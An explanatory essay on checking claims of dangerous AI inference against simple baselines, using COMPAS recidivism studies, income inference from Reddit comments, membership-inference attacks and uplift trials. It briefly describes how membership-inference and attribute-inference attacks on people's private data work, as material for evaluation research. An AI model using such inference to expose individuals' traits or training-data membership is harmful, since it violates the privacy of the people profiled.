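# Testing Claims of Dangerous AI Inference Against Simple Baselines

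## What it means to say that a model can infer something

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in the United States use its ratings in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with a linear formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. The formula was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which they said used 137 features. COMPAS was 65.2% accurate, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The maker of COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk rating uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. By equivant's count, the difference in complexity is much smaller,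 but the formula is still nearly as accurate.

Researchers and companies make similar claims about many AI systems, reporting models that guess a stranger's income or sexual orientation, detect whether a given text was in another model's training data, or explain how to carry out a hazardous procedure. Each of these is a claim about an *inference capability*, the ability to work out an unstated fact from the evidence given. A *baseline* is a simpler method, scored on the same cases, that the model must beat for the claim to hold. It can be a two-variable formula, a guess from population statistics, an untrained person or an internet search. Some alarming results are no better than a baseline, while others have held up against every baseline tried. Telling them apart requires first stating exactly what the model is claimed to infer.

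### The four parts of an inference claim

The claim "COMPAS can predict reoffending" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the evidence the model receives, what it must infer, the population it is applied to and the score used to measure its success.

For COMPAS, the evidence comes from a questionnaire. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. If equivant is right that the risk rating uses only six inputs, most of the answers don't affect it, and the tool's accuracy doesn't show how useful those answers are.

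The target in Dressel and Farid's study was a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the last arrest. But researchers rarely observe crimes directly and rely on what police and courts record. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated and extended the study with four datasets, defining recidivism as rearrest in three of them and return to prison in the fourth. In all four, someone who commits another burglary but isn't caught is counted as not having reoffended.

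The population was defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the score was accuracy. Changing any of the parts produces a different claim, even if the headline stays the same. Lin and colleagues kept COMPAS and the county but changed the target from any rearrest to rearrest for a violent crime, and accuracy rose from 65% to 89%. The arithmetic below shows why this increase is not evidence that violent crime is easier to predict.

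The same scheme also fits *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an item from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the item and its correct label, can query the model and draw more examples from the source, and then guesses whether the item was in the training set. This gives the attacker a lot of evidence, and the coin flip makes members and non-members equally likely. A real attacker may have less evidence and may face a population in which members are rare.

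*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Researchers using it first state the population that the claim is about. In later items, they define the outcome, report how often it occurs, and give a reason to think that the data represent the population. Anyone who reports that a model can infer people's income needs to specify a population because the claim extends beyond the people in the test data, though engineers who only want a higher benchmark score can often do without one.

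### When an inference is dangerous

Most inferences are harmless. An inference becomes dangerous when it exposes a person, feeds a coercive decision or helps someone do serious harm.

Exposure alone can cause harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns their diagnosis. Carlini and colleagues regard reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset as a privacy violation in itself. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership and certain other sensitive traits, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

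In a coercive decision, an official acts on the inference. *Algorithmic fairness* describes how defendants with high risk ratings lose the chance of a lighter sentence or an early release. Errors matter as much as correct inferences, because a wrong rating can keep someone in prison who would never have reoffended.

Help with serious harm fits the same scheme, though it looks less like inference. The evidence is a request and whatever the model learned in training, and the target is a procedure that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that major developers released some recent models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. It remains very uncertain how much such models raise the actual risk. A would-be weapon maker still faces material obstacles, and the human trials that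 could measure the effect are hard to run.

### Four numbers from one table

Suppose that a tool sorts 100 defendants into three ratings, and that two years later everyone knows who reoffended. The figures are fictitious.

| Tool's rating | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Medium | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Low | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the predicted thing is true. Here it is 10 in 100, or 10%.

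*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right. Computing it requires a threshold that turns the ratings into yes-or-no predictions. If "high" means yes and anything lower means no, the tool is right for 5 people who reoffend and for 27 + 54 = 81 who do not, so its accuracy is 86%. A rule that ignores the defendants and always answers "no" is wrong for the 10 who reoffend and right for the other 90, so its accuracy is 90%. If "medium" also means yes, the tool's accuracy drops to 62%.

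The same arithmetic explains the 89% in Broward County. Police there rearrested 48% of the defendants in the dataset for some crime but only 11% for a violent one. A prediction that nobody will be rearrested for a violent crime is therefore right 89% of the time, and Lin and colleagues point out that COMPAS was about as accurate.

Yet the fictitious tool's ratings clearly carry some information about who reoffends, since half of the people who reoffend are among the 14 it rated high. *AUC* measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, and it requires no threshold. There are 10 × 90 = 900 ways to pair a person who reoffends with a person who does not. A pair counts as 1 if the person who reoffends has the higher rating, and a tie counts as one half, which is the convention in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*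 (2020).

- Each of the 5 reoffenders rated high outranks 81 people and ties with 9: 5 × (81 + 4.5) = 427.5.
- Each of the 3 rated medium outranks 54 and ties with 27: 3 × (54 + 13.5) = 202.5.
- Each of the 2 rated low outranks nobody and ties with 54: 2 × 27 = 54.

The sum is 684, and 684 / 900 gives an AUC of 0.76. The rule that always answers "no" gives everyone the same score, so all 900 pairs are ties and its AUC is 450 / 900 = 0.5, the same as guessing. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) explains that this value stays at 0.5 whatever the base rate.

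AUC takes in the whole ranking, though, and a user of the tool may care only about the top of it. The *true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of true cases that a method catches when it wrongly flags only a set, small share of the false ones. Allow a false-positive rate of 10%, which here means 9 of the 90 people who do not reoffend. The tool can then flag everyone with a high rating, and it catches 5 of the 10 who reoffend, a true-positive rate of 50%. Flagging people at random would catch 10%. (A graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve; AUC stands for the area under it.)

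If the tool must produce no false positives, it can flag nobody, because nine people who do not reoffend share its top rating. A second tool gives a high rating to five of the ten reoffenders and a low rating to everybody else. Its AUC is 0.75, slightly below the first tool's, but it identifies half of the reoffenders with no false positives.

Differences like this matter a great deal in privacy research. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that is certain about 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. They found that accuracy was also misleading for a real attack, which guesses that an item was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. On an even mix of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of items it most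 confidently marked as members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. They therefore recommended reporting true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows this recommendation and treats AUC as supplemental.

An official who has to act on a single flag also needs to know the base rate. In the table, 5 of the 14 people with a high rating (36%) reoffend. If half of all defendants reoffended, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would produce 30 flags per 100 people, 25 of them (83%) correct. Richardson and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a classifier at two base rates. At one point on its ROC curve, 87% of its flags were correct when one case in ten was positive, and 39% when one in a hundred was.

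### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who meets a claim of inference can ask three different things about it:

1. Does the model predict above chance?
2. Does it beat a simple method?
3. Does access to it change what people can do?

An AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that a model predicts better than chance. This is a weak test, because chance is the right comparison only for someone who would otherwise know nothing, and courts, advertisers and stalkers all know something already. Suppose that a formula using age and prior convictions sorted the 100 defendants into the same table as the tool. The tool would still predict better than chance, but it would add nothing that a clerk could not work out by hand.

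A score for the model alone cannot show whether access to it changes what people can do. *Uplift* is the gain in what people achieve with an AI system over what they achieve without it. To measure it, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the system or to join the *control arm*, which works without it. In safety studies the control arm often still has basic internet access, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes, so that the comparison is with what people could manage anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. It also criticizes reports of red teaming for rarely including such a comparison. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, tends to stop once the harmful text appears,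 without testing whether a person could use it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students worked with a language model and 34 without. The students with the model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% in the control arm, an uplift of 45 percentage points, or a factor of 2.4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also found uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices with a language model did better on tasks relevant to biosecurity than novices with only the internet.

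Reporting a result as a ratio instead of a difference can change the impression it makes. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. If the control arm scores zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. One of the rheumatology cases would meet that criterion, since 85.3% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly and none of the 34 students in the control arm did. But a larger control arm might well have included a student who made the diagnosis, so this result does not show that unaided students never could.

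Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person just passed on the model's answer. A model that scores well alone may still provide no uplift, because users may ask the wrong things or distrust a correct reply. A model with a modest score can still help, for example by saving a novice weeks of searching.

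Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute reserves uplift studies for harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance from one model version to the next, without human participants. The guidelines include a template for stating a trial's result: the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change in a human outcome with its confidence interval, the comparison condition and the period of the study. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than the trial can support.

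## Stating the claim and listing the baselines it must beat

The first step in testing a claim that a model can infer something is to state the claim so that a result could show it to be false. The second is to list the other explanations for a high score and build a baseline for each.

### Writing a claim that can fail

One such claim is that a language model can infer people's income from their online comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for this task. It gives the model comments by one Reddit user and asks which of five brackets the user's yearly income falls in: none, under $30,000, $30,000 to $60,000, $60,000 to $150,000, or over $150,000. In the sample comments, the user complains about barbershop prices in Zürich and mentions "having high income".

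When a user mentions a high income in their comments, a model can put them in a high bracket with little inference. Researchers therefore have to state whether the claim includes users who mention their income, and how they know the true incomes. If annotators guessed the incomes from the same comments, a high score shows only that the model's guesses match theirs.

The researchers also need a rule for cases where the model declines to answer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to reply "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. If researchers leave the unknowns out of the score, a model that answers only for people who state their salary will look nearly perfect. They can count "Unknown" as wrong or replace it with the most common bracket, as long as they treat the baselines the same way. They also can't assume that the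 model followed the instruction not to use stereotypes.

The finished claim might read:

> The model predicts which of five income brackets a US Reddit user falls in from 50 of the user's comments, none of which states an income. On a test of 1,000 users who reported their income in a survey, its accuracy is at least five percentage points higher than that of the best simple method using the same comments.

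A lead of three points would refute this claim, but no result could refute "the model can infer income", because any model will be right about somebody. The researchers have to judge how large a lead would matter, in this case five points, before they see the scores.

### Eight baselines for the income claim

Suppose the model picks the right bracket for 61% of users. Random guessing among five brackets would be right 20% of the time, so a headline claiming that the model is about three times as accurate as chance would be true. The table lists eight rival explanations of the 61%, each with its baseline. All scores are fictitious.

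| Baseline | For the income claim | Correct | What a tie with the model would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | "$30,000 to $60,000" for everyone | 41% | The score reflects how common that bracket is |
| Population statistics | The commonest bracket for the age group and state that the comments reveal | 45% | The model may know about groups and nothing more about the individual |
| One obvious cue | Whether the user mentions a professional job | 44% | A single proxy can account for the score |
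| Few-feature model | A formula using age, degree, type of job and home ownership | 52% | A clerk with a short form could do as well |
| Word-count classifier | A program that learns which words go with which bracket | 57% | Income shows in vocabulary, and the model need not follow what the user means |
| Existing tool | A marketing program that profiles users by the topics they discuss | 50% | The capability was already on sale |
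| Untrained people | Volunteers who read the same comments | 47% | Any reader could do it, so the model adds only speed and scale |
| Older AI model | A small language model from 2019, trained further on this task | 60% | The capability is not new |

Word counts come within four points of the model, so the claim fails as written.

A *proxy* is an easily seen feature that correlates with the target and can stand in for it, as a professional job does for a high income. A *few-feature model* is a formula fitted on one to four such features. The volunteers provide a *human baseline*, which is people's score on the same task. That score depends on how the researchers recruit, instruct and pay them. The constant guess is also the simplest *blind baseline*, a method without access to the evidence the model is claimed to use. In an uplift trial, the control arm should have the existing tools.

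Some researchers already run several of these methods side by side. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) compares language models with older methods of inferring Twitter users' traits. One is a word-count classifier that gives extra weight to words few users write. Another is BART, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further on 20% of the labelled tweets.

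An inference can be harmful even if a large language model only ties with a simple baseline. In the fictitious results, word counts beat the constant guess by 16 points, so the comments reveal something about income even to a simple method. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) concludes that relatively simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments, and suggests that large language models may be even better at it. The conclusion is already a reason for Reddit users to worry, but testing the suggestion requires comparing large language models with the simpler models on the same users.

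### Accuracy from knowing the average person

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tests whether a model can infer people's traits from the advertisements they see online. Working from single sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got employment status right 53% of the time, compared with 37.83% for human annotators. In a separate test on whole users rather than single sessions, a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the Australian census was right 56.71% of the time. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but they show that a model can beat people by a wide margin without clearly beating a constant guess.

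The census guess did much worse on F1. A method's F1 for a class combines the share of its guesses of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members it identifies. Guessing that everyone works full time gives an F1 of 72% for that class and zero for the other two, which averages to the reported 24.13%. For education, the model's F1 on whole users was 34.37%, nearly three times the baseline's. Researchers should therefore report the constant guess's result on every score they use for the model.

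Psychologists met this problem in the 1950s, when they measured empathy by asking one person to predict another's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that led to a journal article the next year, split the squared error of such predictions into four parts:

- *Elevation*: whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall.
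- *Differential elevation*: whether the judge knows which people give higher answers than others.
- *Stereotype accuracy*: whether the judge knows how the average person answers each question.
- *Differential accuracy*: whether the judge knows how one person's answer to one question departs from all of that.

A judge can do well on elevation and stereotype accuracy without having met the person. Cronbach illustrated the method with eight job candidates who had interviewed one another. They predicted the pattern of average answers well, but their correlations for individual differences were generally low. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but Cronbach also cites N. L. Gage's evidence that judges predict a stranger better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

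Cronbach's algebra shows how this can happen even when the judge has some insight. For example, a judge might estimate IQ, which has a standard deviation of 16. If the estimates have the right average, a standard deviation of *s*, and a correlation of 0.4 with the truth, their mean squared error is *s*² + 16² − 2 × 0.4 × 16 × *s*.

- If the judge spreads the estimates as widely as real IQs (*s* = 16), the error is 307.
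- If the judge gives everyone the average (*s* = 0), it is 256.
- At the best spread, 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, it is 215.

The confident judge knows something about individuals but still predicts less accurately than a constant guess. A language model that predicts extreme incomes from weak evidence can fail in the same way. Its AUC can still be above 0.5, because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

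### One cue, or a few added together

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested how accurately a single attribute can predict an example's class. For each attribute, Holte's program, 1R, makes a rule that predicts the most common class for each value. It then keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Holte compared 1R with C4, then a leading program, which builds decision trees that can use many attributes. On 16 datasets, 1R was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Two datasets accounted for much of this gap, which averaged 3.1 points on the other 14.

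One of the two exceptions was a chess dataset, on which 1R scored 67.6% and C4 99.2%. All but one of its 36 attributes had only two values, which limits a rule based on just one attribute. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) later compared trees that apply one test to each case with trees that apply two in a row. On the chess data, the second test raised accuracy from 66.1% to 86.9%. On four of the 15 datasets in that comparison, the second test added more accuracy than the first. On a breast cancer dataset, both trees did worse than always giving the most common answer. Researchers who try only one simple method can easily pick one that is too weak.

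A model with a few features doesn't need carefully fitted weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) put the variables on a common scale, oriented each so that higher values predicted a higher outcome, and added them up. One test used this method to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors', though only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached a correlation of 0.38 on cases it had not been fitted to. The same three variables with equal weights reached 0.48.

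Equal weights can beat fitted ones because regression weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights. Hogarth and Karelaia worked out mathematically when even a single variable will predict better than several, which depends partly on how much the variables differ in validity and how strongly they correlate with one another.

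In a bankruptcy study that Dawes discusses, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would fail within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. That suggests a simple baseline for the income claim, in which someone who knows the subject names four signs of a high income and each sign present scores one point.

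### Adding to what is already known

A model can also tie with a baseline and still be useful, if the two are right about different people. It should then be judged by whether it improves a prediction that already uses the simple information. Sechrest proposed this standard for psychological tests in *Incremental Validity* (1963). *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) describes it as requiring a test to improve on at least a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. Sechrest's stricter version also required the test to improve on simpler and cheaper tests.

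Adding information improves accuracy in some cases but not others. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study in which six hospital residents diagnosed neurological patients more accurately when they also had the results of a personality test. They also report a review that found no improvement from adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts. To test the income claim, researchers would fit the four-feature formula, add the language model's answer as a fifth input, and check whether the combined formula predicts income for new users more accurately than the original.

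An improvement over the baseline can still mislead if the baseline measures its features badly. Suppose the baseline formula records occupation only as "professional" or "not professional". A language model that recognises a surgeon will improve on it, even if the model infers nothing beyond occupation. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that common regression tests of incremental validity have extremely high false-positive rates, approaching 100% in some cases, because they ignore such measurement error. The rates were highest with large samples, so a bigger test set will not make up for a crude baseline.

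### Are gains over simple methods real?

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated classifiers disappears in practice. He took ten datasets at random and compared the error rates from always guessing the largest class and from linear discriminant analysis (a 1930s method that separates classes with a straight boundary) with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. On the Pima dataset these were 35.0%, 22.1% and 19.8%. The linear method therefore achieved 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage points by which the best published result improved on guessing, or 85%. This was the lowest share of the ten, and on seven datasets the share was above 90%.

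Hand then argued that the small remaining gain often depends on fine details that change between the test and real use. In his example of 92,258 loans from a British bank, a decision tree at first did better than the linear method, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait about that long to learn who had repaid before it could build the model.

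Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted most of Hand's premises but not the conclusion. He compared the errors in the same ten results as ratios. On more than half the datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. Friedman pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many mistakes, misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much.

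Hand replied in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that both readings were right and suited different uses. Ratios make sense for zip codes, which change little, but where populations shift, even a tenfold reduction in a tiny error rate may mean nothing. For the fictitious income results, the two readings agree. Word counts achieve 16 of the model's 20 points of improvement over the constant guess and make only 10% more errors than the model.

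The claim about real use has less evidence than the claim about diminishing returns. Stine (2006), in another *Comment*, had expected many more examples of complex models failing. Hand answered that for any single example, a critic could build an even more elaborate model that handled it. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test. Holte added an exception, that a small difference between two classifiers can be meaningful if only the base rate and the costs of errors are unknown, because researchers can compare the classifiers across all possible values.

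In his reply, Hand also gave a reason why simple boundaries work so well. People usually choose variables that they expect to separate the classes. With raw comments, nobody has chosen the variables in advance, so a sophisticated model may have an advantage in finding the relevant facts, even if a simple formula could combine them just as well.

### What makes a baseline strong

Hand and Friedman agreed that comparisons often favour the new method. Its inventors usually run the comparisons and know how to get the best out of their own method but not out of its rivals. Friedman tends to ignore the apparent winner of such a study and look at how the other methods rank.

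A *strong naive baseline* is a simple method built with enough effort that beating it is meaningful. It has the same information as the model. If the model reads 50 comments per user, the volunteers and the word-count classifier get all 50 too. A marketing program that also knows the user's address has more information, so comparing the model with it is a different kind of comparison.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same training data, as far as possible. This is hard to arrange because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text and may need no labelled users (those with known incomes), while a word-count classifier can't work without them. Researchers can offer the same labelled users to both methods and report what each one used. If the classifier needed 5,000 labelled users to tie with a model that needed none, the tie shows that the information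 is in the words, but not that a stalker without such data could have extracted it without the model.

Tuning should also be comparable. Researchers who try 20 prompts for the model should try a similar number of settings for the classifier, and choose both the prompt and the settings using data from users outside the test set. They should also choose the baselines before they see any results. Hand quotes a half-serious "ping-pong theorem" from the statistician Bruce Hoadley: if two teams keep showing each other their scores, each can keep building a model that beats the other's.

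A baseline can also be unfairly strong, for example if its rule is chosen using the test answers. Holte's 1R chooses its rule before testing, but Holte also scored a variant called 1R*, which tries all the candidate rules on the test cases and reports the best result. Holte presented 1R* as an upper limit on what a better way of choosing rules could achieve. On a dataset of only 57 cases, C4 scored 77.2%, which was higher than 1R's 71.5% but lower than 1R*'s 87.4%.

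A simple method can exploit quirks of the test set even when nobody looks at the answers. Suppose the researchers found their high earners on an investing forum and their low earners on a student forum. A classifier trained on some of these users will learn to tell the two forums apart by their vocabulary and do very well on the other users, though it may be unable to predict income anywhere else. A language model that wasn't trained on these users lacks this advantage and may appear to do worse. Scoring both methods on users from a third forum would show whether the classifier had learned anything about income.

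## Few-feature models and untrained people: reoffending and life outcomes

Two of these baselines, the few-feature formula and the untrained reader, became well known through Dressel and Farid's comparison with COMPAS. Later experiments reused data on the same defendants but changed what participants had to predict and whether they received feedback on their predictions. Under some of those conditions people did far worse, while the simple formula still performed about as well as COMPAS.

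### Four hundred strangers against COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica had published data on 7,214 pretrial defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, including whether they reoffended within two years. Dressel and Farid took a random sample of 1,000 defendants and recruited about 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each one would commit another crime within two years. Twenty participants judged each defendant. After each answer, participants saw whether they were right and their accuracy so far.

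The descriptions gave seven facts about each defendant: sex, age, criminal charge, the degree of the charge (misdemeanor or felony), and the numbers of adult prior convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanor charges. Wired's *Crime-Predicting Algorithms May Not Fare Much Better Than Untrained Humans* (2018) reproduces the template. Lin and colleagues count five risk factors in the same descriptions, apparently because they treat the charge and its degree as one factor and all juvenile offences as another. Seven is the more useful count here because a formula takes each fact as a separate input. A second group of participants also saw the defendant's race.

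On average, the participants who did not see race were right 62% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that this difference was statistically significant, so COMPAS was more accurate than the typical participant. The tie reported in the headlines came from pooling the answers of the 20 people who judged each defendant. Their majority answer was right 67.0% of the time, or 66.5% among those who saw race. Always predicting that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

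If each of 20 people independently had a 62% chance of being right about every defendant, pooling their answers by majority vote would raise accuracy to about 86%. Pooling the participants' real answers helped much less, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed those answers and found that, on average, 80% of the people judging the same defendant agreed. They also fitted models that reconstructed both the participants' judgements and the COMPAS scores from the defendants' records. For both, the number of prior crimes mattered most, followed by age.

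### Why two features were enough

Dressel and Farid then tested a logistic regression on the same facts the participants had been given. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With all seven features it was 66.6% accurate, against 65.4% for COMPAS in that comparison, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). With only age and the number of previous convictions it was about 67% accurate, so the other five features did not measurably improve accuracy.

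Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) quotes Farid as calling it "kind of obvious" that young people with many convictions are high-risk. A year earlier, a team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University had similarly found that rules using age, sex and prior convictions, short enough to fit on a business card, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

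Tan and colleagues show where these two features stop helping. COMPAS and the participants were both right for 49% of the defendants. These were the easy cases, since those who reoffended had 7.9 prior crimes on average and those who did not had 0.34. COMPAS and the participants were both wrong for another 18.9%, who looked just like the rest in age and prior crimes. They disagreed about the remaining 32%, and each was right about half the time. These defendants also had unremarkable records, and combining the scores improved predictions only slightly.

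The maker of COMPAS, equivant, objected that the study lacked an independent validation sample, meaning cases not used to fit the model. Lin and colleagues later fitted their own logistic regression on the 6,214 defendants outside the sample of 1,000 and tested it on the 1,000, where it was 68% accurate. That removes the worry about reused cases, but the formula might still fail in another county.

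*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* warns that typing mistakes and missing answers are common when staff enter up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, and that people with long criminal histories sometimes get low scores. A two-feature formula that predicts equally well gives staff fewer chances to make data-entry mistakes, and a defendant can check the result by hand.

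A simple formula can still be unfair. Participants who did not know defendants' race wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 27% of the white defendants who did not. As Wired notes, the number of convictions can serve as a proxy for race. Anyone who builds a baseline from seemingly neutral features should therefore check its errors by group, as they would for the model.

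### When people stopped keeping up

Lin and colleagues suspected that the original experiment had made the task unusually easy for people by showing them only facts that predict reoffending, telling them the right answer after each case, and using a group in which almost half reoffended. To test this, they ran four experiments in which 645 participants made 32,250 predictions. Participants chose a probability on a 30-point scale, which the researchers could convert to a yes-or-no prediction using a 50% cutoff.

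Two experiments used the Broward County sample, one to predict any rearrest and the other to predict rearrest for a violent crime. In both, the researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback after each answer or no feedback. To give the feedback group time to learn, the researchers scored only the last 10 of that group's 50 answers.

| Method | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
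|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 52% | 89% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the original tie. Feedback made little difference there, because someone who says "yes" about half the time is already close to the correct rate.

In the second column, that habit leads to many errors. People without feedback were wrong about 40 of every 100 defendants. Only 11 in 100 were rearrested for a violent crime, so at least 29 of the 40 errors were false alarms. Telling participants the base rate, explicitly and repeatedly, made little difference. Seeing their predictions of violence repeatedly turn out wrong did help. People who got feedback said "yes" less often, but even after 50 cases they were less accurate than a rule that ignores the defendant.

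This matters for the claim that COMPAS is no better than a person, because judges seldom find out what happened to the people they sentence. A human baseline with instant feedback represents somebody who has had training that most judges never get. It matters much less for the comparison with a formula. The logistic regression used the same few facts as the participants and was at least as accurate as COMPAS in both columns. (In the second, so was "always no", which is why accuracy can't settle that comparison.)

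The other two experiments used data on a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which scores ten areas of a person's life. One dataset covered 311 people in a midwestern state, 29% of whom reoffended, and the other covered 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, 9% of whom reoffended. Some participants saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests, while others read a paragraph with a sentence on each of the ten areas, such as a serious drinking problem that interferes with work. People again did worse than both the tool and the researchers' own formula, especially without feedback. The longer description hardly improved participants' accuracy, and it did not at first seem to help the formula either.

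Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. The two studies conflict less than the dispute suggests, because Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result whenever they kept the original conditions.

### What accuracy hid

The longer descriptions did help the formula, but in a way that accuracy could not measure. In the LSI-R data, very few people had more than a 50% chance of reoffending, so the best yes-or-no answer was "no" for nearly everybody. Suppose a formula using only age, sex and arrests gives two people a 9% chance each, and the fuller description changes this to 4% for one and 35% for the other. The difference would help a probation officer who has time to visit only one of them. But the formula's answer is still "no" for both, so its accuracy stays the same.

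AUC depends on the order of the predictions, so it reflects the change. By this measure, Lin and colleagues' formula improved with the additional information, while people improved little or not at all. The researchers also calculated what share of those who reoffended were in the half of the group that each method rated riskiest. Random order would put 50% there. With full descriptions and the 9% base rate, the share was 58% for people without feedback, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the formula. At the 29% base rate, the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. With only the short descriptions, people generally ranked defendants about as well as the tool and the formula did.

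The additional facts did not confuse people, but people failed to use them and performed much the same with or without them. The formula had been fitted to other cases from the same population, which showed how much weight to give a drinking problem or a lost job. People who received no feedback had no such cases to learn from. The experiment therefore supports using a fitted formula over a person's unaided judgement, but it is weaker evidence about what people could do with the same practice.

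Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found that the original participants' answers, treated as probabilities, were barely better than always saying 50%, another weakness that accuracy and AUC had not exposed. Bansak took the share of the 20 participants who said "yes" as the crowd's probability of reoffending and scored it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.240, while a logistic regression with the same seven features scored between 0.203 and 0.222, depending on which defendants were in the test sample.

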